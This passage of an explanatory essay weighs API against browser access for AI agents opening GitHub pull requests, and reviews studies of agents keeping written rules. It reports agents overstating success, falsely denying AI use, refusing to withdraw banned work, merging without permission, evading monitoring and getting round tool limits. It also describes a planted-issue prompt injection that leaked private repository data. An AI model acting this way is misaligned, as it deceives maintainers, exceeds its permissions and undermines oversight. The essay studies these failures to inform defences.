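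To open a draft pull request in a browser, the agent loads the repository's page, picks the two branches from menus, types the title and description, finds the draft option and presses a button. After each step it has to check the page to see what happened. It may click before a menu has loaded, or open an ordinary pull request instead of a draft.

API requests go wrong too. A valid request can still have the wrong `base`, such as an old release branch. Some agents also garble the message before they send it. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), agents could keep notes between tasks, and in them they repeatedly warned about quotation marks in command-line requests. They dealt with this by writing the message to a temporary file first. Whether an agent uses the API or a browser, the connection may drop just after GitHub creates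 the pull request, so an agent that gets no reply should check whether the pull request exists before trying again.

| | API request | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent works from | Named fields and a structured reply | Screenshots or a text outline of the page |
| Typical mistake | A valid request with a wrong value | A wrong click or a missed step |
| Sign of success | The pull request's number and settings | A new page that the agent has to interpret |
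| Record the operator can keep | The exact request and reply | Clicks and screenshots |
| Permissions | Those of the token | Those of the logged-in account |

A finished pull request looks much the same whether the agent used the API or a browser, and GitHub shows the account and the time in both cases. The operator's own records differ more. If the operator saves the API requests, a simple program can search a thousand of them for any that skipped the draft stage, which takes much less work than searching a thousand screenshots.

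Permissions make the biggest difference to safety. With GitHub's narrowest kind of token, a user can limit the agent to one repository, choose the kinds of action it may take there, and set an expiry date. An agent using a browser logged in as the photo program's maintainer can do almost anything the maintainer can, including inviting collaborators and changing the settings of unrelated projects. GitHub asks for the password again before some of the most sensitive actions, which helps a little.

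If the maintainer instead gave the agent an old-style token that covers every repository they can reach, and logged the browser in to a separate account with access only to the photo program, the browser would be the safer route. The separate account would still offer less precise control than a good token, because write access comes as a bundle of permissions. Narrow tokens are also less precise than they sound. On GitHub, the permission to push a branch also covers merging a pull request, so the project needs branch rules to prevent the agent from merging.

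### What browser agents could do in 2024

Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, made the best early case for APIs. They built three agents on GPT-4o. The browsing agent clicked and typed, and read each page as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of its buttons, links and fields. The API agent wrote Python code that sent requests to the site. The hybrid agent could do either at each step.

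The researchers tested them on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, including GitLab, a map, a shop and a forum modelled on Reddit. WebArena checks whether the agent found the right answer, reached the right page or made the right change to the site.

| Agent | Success on all tasks | Success on GitLab tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 14.8% | 12.8% |
| API | 29.2% | 43.9% |
| Hybrid | 38.9% | 44.4% |

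In one GitLab task, agents had to count the commits a certain user had made to a project. The browsing agent logged in, found the commit list and scrolled through it until its 15 steps ran out, then answered zero. The API agent got the number with three lines of code.

On GitLab, adding a browser to the API agent raised its success rate by only half a percentage point. GitLab's API has 988 endpoints (addresses that each handle one kind of request), which covered most of what the tasks needed. The forum had only 18 endpoints at first, and the API agent succeeded on 9.4% of its tasks. After the researchers wrote 13 more, the agent's success rate doubled to 18.9%, but the hybrid agent, which could also browse, reached 51.9%. Song and colleagues also examined 100 tasks from the whole benchmark and found that an agent with only the API had no way to complete half of them.

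Even when browser agents were weak, the evidence favoured trying the API first and keeping a browser in reserve. OpenHands' system prompt contains similar advice, which may not be a coincidence, since the researchers ran their agents in OpenHands and one of them, Graham Neubig, co-founded the company behind it. The study gives less support to OpenHands' GitHub skill, which bans using the browser for GitHub, although the ban would have done little harm on a site with an API as complete as GitLab's.

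### The gap in 2026

Browser agents then improved quickly. OpenAI's first computer-use agent, which worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, scored 58.1% on WebArena, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). That is about four times the browsing agent's score in *Beyond Browsing*.

Bechard and colleagues, who work at the business software company ServiceNow, ran the most useful recent comparison for code hosts. They gave four models 729 tasks on three business systems, of which 192 were GitLab tasks adapted from WebArena. One agent used a browser. Another worked in a terminal and wrote its own API requests. A third could use only a ready-made set of tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These are the GitLab results, with the average cost of running the model for one task:

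| Model | Browser | Terminal | MCP tools | Browser cost | Terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 76.5% | 45.2% | $0.88 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.9% | 80.2% | 46.8% | $0.85 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 71.3% | 47.9% | $0.17 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.9% | $0.22 | $0.06 |

The browser agent came out ahead with every model, reversing the 2024 result. But each figure has a sampling error of about three points, so only GPT-5.4's ten-point gap looks clearly larger than chance. Some tasks also favor the browser because they involve social actions such as starring a project, which takes one click on the website but requires an agent using the API to look up an identifier first. Fixing issue 212 requires no such actions. Across all three systems, the browser and terminal agents scored within about a point of each other for three of the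 models, and the terminal agent was well ahead with Gemini.

The terminal agent cost 4 to 60 cents less per GitLab task with every model. That hardly matters for one pull request, but a company running 10,000 such tasks would save $400 to $6,000.

The researchers also checked every request that changed data and found that unintended changes were rare with both the API and browsing. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on how safe the two are in ordinary use, and it doesn't favour the API. However, the audit covered the requests that agents sent, not the state in which they left each system, and nobody was trying to trick the agents.

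The gap between the two agents that used the API was much larger, with the terminal agent beating the one with MCP tools by 23 to 33 points on GitLab. The MCP agent had 81 tools, but none could add a member to a project, and the tools for milestones were off by default. Even on the tasks that all three agents could attempt, the MCP agent succeeded on 67–71% and the terminal agent on 74–83%, partly because some MCP tools left out fields that the API accepts. When the researchers replaced the MCP tools with a single tool that could send any API request, most of the difference disappeared.

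An instruction to "use the API" therefore leaves many choices open. Trying MCP tools first, as OpenHands' later skill requires, works well if the agent notices when a tool can't do the job. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison on one software task, 12.9% of spending on runs with MCP tools produced no completed work, compared with 2.2% for the command line. Only six of 21 runs used the MCP tools exclusively. The wording of an interface can also affect how an agent behaves, even when the available actions are the same. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), a small model playing a text game about household chores made 57.1 calls per task through MCP and 46.9 through a command line.

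Tests outside code hosts also show that coverage matters more than the kind of interface. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in desktop programs such as spreadsheets and audio editors. The best agent that worked from the screen completed 59.1%, and the best one limited to a set of commands completed 48.2%. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions they checked. After they added missing commands, the command-line agent's score rose to 69.3%. They treat that score as an upper bound because they used their own answer checks to identify the missing commands.

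In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave agents the same operations through an API and through the screen, for tasks such as finding a way through a building or marking objects in a video. The results were within four points of each other, and each method scored higher in two of the four comparisons. These tasks are very different from pull requests. *Programming with Pixels* (2025) tested agents that write software by operating a code editor on screen. Aggarwal and Welleck report that in this kind of programming, successive Claude models working only from the screen have come closer to those with help from an API.

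On this evidence, a strict API rule no longer makes agents much more reliable on a code host. It still saves money, and it may help weaker models. In the desktop tests, the best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, but one of the smaller models completed only 19.3%.

### GitHub's rate limits and terms

GitHub also applies slightly different rules to API access and browsing. According to its *Rate limits for the REST API*, a user with a token can normally send up to 5,000 API requests an hour. Without a token, the limit is 60, and the requests can read only public data. GitHub also allows at most 900 points a minute, counting most requests that read something as one point and most that change something as five.

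A separate limit covers new content, such as issues, comments and pull requests. GitHub generally allows 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour, with lower limits for some kinds. This limit also counts what a user does on the website, so an agent can't avoid it by switching to a browser. An agent that goes over a limit gets an error and has to wait. If it keeps sending requests, GitHub may ban the integration.

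These limits protect GitHub's servers much better than they protect maintainers. The account that opened 12 pull requests on DataFusion in under three hours used less than 1% of the general allowance for new content.

GitHub's terms of service don't let bots register accounts, but a person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks and is responsible for whatever it does. Each person can have one free machine account besides their personal one, so an agent can have its own name and permissions. A separate account would make the agent's pull requests easier to recognise, and it is also the simplest way to limit what a browser agent can do. Users may not share tokens to get around the rate limits, and GitHub can suspend an account's API access for excessive use.

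GitHub's scraping rules seem to favour the API. They define scraping as extracting information through an automated process, such as a bot, but exclude collection through the API. A browser agent that copies hundreds of issues may therefore be scraping, while an API agent that collects the same issues is not. In practice the distinction changes little, because GitHub's restrictions on how people may use the information, including a ban on using it for spam, apply however they got it. The bans on excessive bulk activity and automated starring also apply to both routes. Neither set of rules contains a general ban on letting an agent operate the website.

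### What the API leaves out

An agent that uses the API misses some of what a person would see on the website. Many projects, including AutoGPT, have a template for pull request descriptions, which GitHub's website automatically puts in the description box. An agent that opens a pull request through the API sends whatever description it has written, and the API's response doesn't indicate that a template exists. If the project requires its template, the agent's work could be wasted. The template is an ordinary file in the repository, so this is easy to fix by instructing the agent to look for it.

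Missing information can also make a failed action look successful. Bechard and colleagues describe tasks in which an administrator had to act as another user in ServiceNow. The terminal agent called what seemed to be the right endpoint and got a success response, but nothing had changed because the feature depended on the browser's login session. It failed all of these tasks, although a browser agent could switch users in two clicks. An agent that changes something through an API should therefore read it back, for example by fetching pull request 213 and checking that it is a draft.

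Zhou and colleagues saw a related problem in desktop programs. People who work on screen get default names and settings without thinking about them, while an agent using commands has to supply them itself. When agents couldn't learn a program's conventions from the commands, they often invented plausible ones.

Some functions have no public API, such as ServiceNow's drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows. AutoGPT's licence agreement, which uses a browser login, is a similar case. An API-only agent would have to leave such tasks to its user, which is probably good for a legal agreement but would be a nuisance for routine work.

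The most serious objection to the API is speed. An agent with a broad token can change hundreds of things before anyone notices. GitHub's general limit is 900 points a minute and each change uses five, so an agent can make about 180 changes a minute. If it misread an instruction to clean up old pull requests, it could close all 500 open on DataFusion in about three minutes. A browser agent would need several steps for each one, so a maintainer who saw the first few notifications would have some time to stop it. But slowness is a poor safeguard, and it gets worse as browser agents get faster. A token that can't close other people's pull requests would be much better, but GitHub's permissions aren't that specific. The operator therefore needs a check between the agent and GitHub, such as the limit on closures in GitHub Agentic Workflows.

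### Instructions planted in an issue

Prompt injection works through the API as well as through a browser. Suppose a stranger comments on issue 212, instructing any agent that reads the comment to include the maintainer's private files in its fix. A browser agent reads the comment on the page, while an API agent receives the same text in a field called `body`. The field's name identifies the text as a comment, but a language model still has to read it to do its job and may follow the instruction.

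In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on GitHub. Its researchers planted an issue in a public test repository and had an agent look through the repository's open issues. The agent then copied information from the same user's private repositories into a public pull request. It did this through GitHub's MCP tools, without a browser, so OpenHands' API rule would not have prevented it, but a token limited to the public repository would have, because the agent couldn't have read the private ones.

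The API reduces some of an agent's exposure to planted text. An agent that requests only issue 212 and its comments doesn't read the sidebar or a page it opened by mistake. An agent that browses freely may come across planted text on any site it visits. But the API returns the raw text of a comment, which can include passages the website doesn't display, so a maintainer who checks the page may miss something the agent has read.

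### Limiting the token instead of the route

Bechard and colleagues prefer the terminal because it is flexible and costs less, but they don't claim that it makes an agent safe. They argue for controlling an agent through its credentials, because blocking particular commands does little when a single permitted command for web requests gives the agent the whole API. In their ServiceNow test with one model, 97.3% of the terminal agent's actions were such requests. They recommend accounts limited to one role, read-only credentials for agents that only need to look things up, and records kept by the platform.

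Bechard and colleagues also suggest a small program that holds the token and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent never sees the token, and the program can record or refuse each request. GitHub Agentic Workflows goes further by leaving every write to a separate job. But Bechard and colleagues didn't build or test such a program, and their own agents could read the credentials they were using.

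A short list of permitted tools gives only weak protection. In 12 of the ServiceNow tasks, the agent with ready-made tools needed data that none of them offered, so it used one of them to create a script and ran the script on ServiceNow's server to get the data. A direct request for the same data would have been easier for an auditor to spot. An account without permission to create scripts would have stopped the agent, whichever tools it had.

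The API gives an agent exact fields, clear errors and lower costs, and it makes useful records easier to keep, but it doesn't limit what the agent can reach. A token with narrow permissions or a separate account does that, and a separate account also works in a browser. Records let someone find and undo a mistake only if the operator keeps them and somebody reads them. The API is still the better default for opening pull request 213, mostly because it makes narrow tokens and searchable records easier to set up.

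*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends a similar order, with structured requests first and the screen as a fallback. It applies the same rules to both. The fallback can often be a logged-out browser, which lets the agent see how the photo program's manual looks on the page but not open, change or merge anything.

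## Whether agents keep to written limits

In experiments from 2026, agents followed more than half of the written rules that researchers could check, but they did very badly on rules that told them to give up work or leave it to a person. These results partly support both people who limit agents through instructions, assuming that agents will mostly follow them, and people who prefer permissions because they assume that some agents won't.

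An agent that opens a second pull request for the same issue may never have seen the one-per-issue limit, or it may have misread it, received a conflicting instruction, or seen the limit and broken it anyway. These failures need different remedies, even though each leaves the maintainer with the same extra pull request.

### Compliance in real projects and in tests

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the agent instruction files of real projects with commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made to those projects. They had a language model write a script to check each rule that leaves evidence in the files, such as a naming convention, and were able to check 2,053 rules. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents always followed 54.4% of the rules and never followed 37.3%.

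This split is partly due to small samples, since about a quarter of the rules applied to only one commit, but it largely persisted when the researchers kept only rules that applied to at least five. The scripts are a bigger concern because only 71% of those in a hand-checked sample tested what the rule required. Some were too strict and others passed commits by default, so the true compliance rate could be higher or lower. Agents may also have followed some rules by habit rather than because of the file.

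Rules about the development process, such as branching and commit format, are the most similar to a pull request limit. Agents followed these 50 rules 34% of the time on average. The difference in compliance between these and other kinds of rules was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded rules with few commits.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They took 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects and gave agents 500 bugs to fix in those projects. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. They fixed most of the bugs but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. None of these models is among the strongest now available, so the best agents may do better.

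About half of the violations in successful runs were in how the agent worked, for example committing a change without first running the tests. A maintainer who reads only the finished pull request can't see these violations.

### Rules the agent never saw

Many of the agents in that test had not read the rules. The prompt gave them the web addresses of the project's documentation and told them to look there before starting, but in 71.1% of runs they never tried. When the researchers put the rules in a local file instead, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. Compliance rose by about nine points overall, and by much more for some kinds of rule. These are the results for the agents that ran in OpenHands:

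| Kind of rule | Agent had to fetch the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming style | 84.2% | 85.9% |

Compliance with style rules barely improved, probably because models already write in the usual style. Git rules vary more between projects, so an agent has to read them.

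In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) found that agents rarely look for rules when nobody tells them to. They gave four agents 106 issues from projects with AI policies. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations came from runs in which the agent hadn't opened it.

The remedy is to put the rule in a file that the agent's software loads automatically, as AutoGPT did after agents ignored its wiki. OpenHands' limit is already in its system prompt, so its own agent should rarely miss it. A project that wants to reach outside contributors' agents can use AGENTS.md, but the rule will share that file with other instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found a median length of 818 words, and a tenth of projects had more than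 3,000. None of these experiments compared long and short versions of the same rules, so they don't show how much a long file weakens each rule in it.

An agent may also lose track of a rule during a long session. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested for this in three-step tasks. Automatic checkers flagged slightly more problems per 100 lines in the last step than in the first, but the difference could have been chance, and every flag that Dhuri reviewed was a false alarm. Three steps are also few compared with a full day's work. Until there is better evidence, an operator could have the tool that opens pull requests repeat the limit at each use.

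### Misread and conflicting rules

Dhuri's main experiment shows how an agent can break one rule by following another. In October, Dhuri gave four agents small programming tasks, with and without a 278-word rules file. The agents included Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. These models are much newer than those in the other tests.

The file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which the tasks didn't ask for. These are codes that stop a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. Three agents left the keys out. Codex added them as a requirement, and its pass rate on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Codex's own tests passed, so it sometimes reported success on work that failed most of the hidden tests.

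Calling this disobedience would be unfair, because Dhuri hadn't noticed the conflict when writing the file and the hidden tests followed Dhuri's view of which rule should take priority. Each agent also did each task only once, so Codex might act differently on another run.

Conflicts between projects are harder to avoid. Among Python web frameworks, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits it. An agent whose system prompt tells it to always include the number will break Flask's rule. Whoever writes the prompt should say which instructions take priority, for example that the project's rules override the prompt on commit format. When the priority is unclear, the agent should ask its user.

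If agents misread a rule, it needs better wording. Voria and colleagues recommend giving one concrete action per rule and avoiding vague phrases such as "when appropriate". OpenHands' "one per session/issue" falls short of that standard because it is ambiguous. A clearer version would be "Before opening a pull request, search for open ones that fix the same issue. If you opened one, push to it." Testing the new wording on a few sample tasks should expose most misreadings before a maintainer has to deal with them.

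### Rules that agents saw and broke

Better wording and placement help much less when a rule requires the agent to stop. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of rule under different conditions. In one, they quoted the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically. In another, they waited until the agent had broken the rule, then sent it one message that identified the violated clause and asked for a correction. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four:

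| Rule | No help | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |
| Don't contribute AI-written work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

After a correction, agents usually ran a missing check or added a disclosure, but they seldom withdrew a finished contribution. GPT-5.5 kept its work in all 30 cases where it was told that the project banned AI contributions and was asked to withdraw.

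In these runs, the user had asked for a fix and the project had forbidden one. An agent that puts its user's request first will go ahead, so the runs don't show pure defiance. Some of the false statements are harder to excuse. Agents ticked a box declaring that nobody had used AI, and two of them sometimes signed their work as Claude while running other companies' models.

The samples are small, with about 30 runs per agent for most rules and ten or fewer for the rule about leaving a step to a person. Even a count of zero in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 12%. But the same pattern appeared with all four agents, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

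Agents also break rules in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them and overstating success in about as many. Some agents merged pull requests into the main branch without permission. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it anyway, which is very clear evidence that they knowingly broke a rule.

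### Claude's workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside code hosts. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and accessed data without the required token or fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

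Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and one police department received an invented tip. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software catches such behaviour. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic says the software blocked every case in the company's report. Anthropic didn't say how many cases it found or how many sessions it reviewed, so nobody can work out a rate.

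The report often supports permissions more strongly than instructions, but it also shows that permissions can fail. Claude found a way past the limits on the fetching tool, even though they were technical restrictions.

Agents can also receive false information about their limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A working network block would have prevented the access regardless of what Claude believed about those systems.

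The best remedy for an agent that has seen a rule and may break it anyway is a check that the agent can't change. Dhuri placed a filter between the agents and a mock web service. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of 90 runs, and the filter blocked every attempt. Three of the five runs had no rules file and two had one, which is too few to tell whether the file discouraged such requests. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and none came from Claude Code or Codex, the other two agents in this part of the test.

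### The case for trusting newer models

Those clean results for Claude Code and Codex support the reply that newer models need less enforcement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's responses.

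Tests may also make agents look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for models that often misjudged a test's purpose, and telling a model the correct purpose improved its results. The compliance rates in the other studies could be too low for the same reason, though those studies cover many ordinary project rules with little connection to safety.

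Newer models haven't improved at everything. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks without help in 92% of runs, compared with 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it was no more likely to withdraw banned work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving a user's changes alone. According to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026), Anthropic said in October that its alignment training wasn't yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

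How reliable an agent needs to be depends on the damage it can do. If one in 10,000 of the 110 million pull requests that agents started in September had broken a limit of one per issue, maintainers across GitHub would have received 11,000 extra pull requests, and few would have noticed. If the same number of agents had force-pushed over other people's commits, thousands of people could have lost work. Agents may therefore follow written instructions reliably enough for the pull request limit long before they do so reliably enough for the rule on preserving existing work.

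Written rules can also prohibit repeated fixes while allowing new ones, which stricter token permissions can't do. If the instruction were removed because agents sometimes ignore it, the software would have to enforce a cruder limit.

The two approaches can also work together. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed rule may go unnoticed. A separate program can check this. A search step like the one projects can add to GitHub Agentic Workflows could find pull request 213 and, instead of cancelling the run, direct the agent to push its commits there. The agent would still judge whether its work and the pull request address the same problem. An operator who wants a firm limit could have the program block the request until a person approves it.

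### The missing test of the pull request limit

None of these studies measures whether agents keep to one pull request per issue. Yang and colleagues didn't test any numerical limits. Dang and colleagues had each agent submit its pull request as text. Their OpenHands agents kept the OpenHands system prompt, which probably included the limit, but the task gave them no opportunity to break it.

The closest results suggest that whether agents keep to one pull request per issue would depend on what they have to do instead of opening another. Agents followed about 90% of the Git rules once they had them in a local file, and pushing to an existing branch is a similar task. An agent that finds its own earlier pull request can follow the limit and still deliver its fix by pushing to that branch. If the earlier pull request belongs to a stranger, the agent usually can't push to it and may have to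 abandon finished work, which is what agents did worst in the tests. Searching for existing pull requests before starting would help too, because the agent would have less work to abandon.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put the photo program on a mock code host with pull request 213 already open, ask agents to fix issue 212, and count the new pull requests. Some agents would get no limit, some OpenHands' wording, and some the clearer version with a search. The researchers could vary who had opened pull request 213 and how long the agent had been working. They should also record whether each agent found 213 before opening another pull request, to distinguish agents that didn't know about it from those that knew and opened another anyway.
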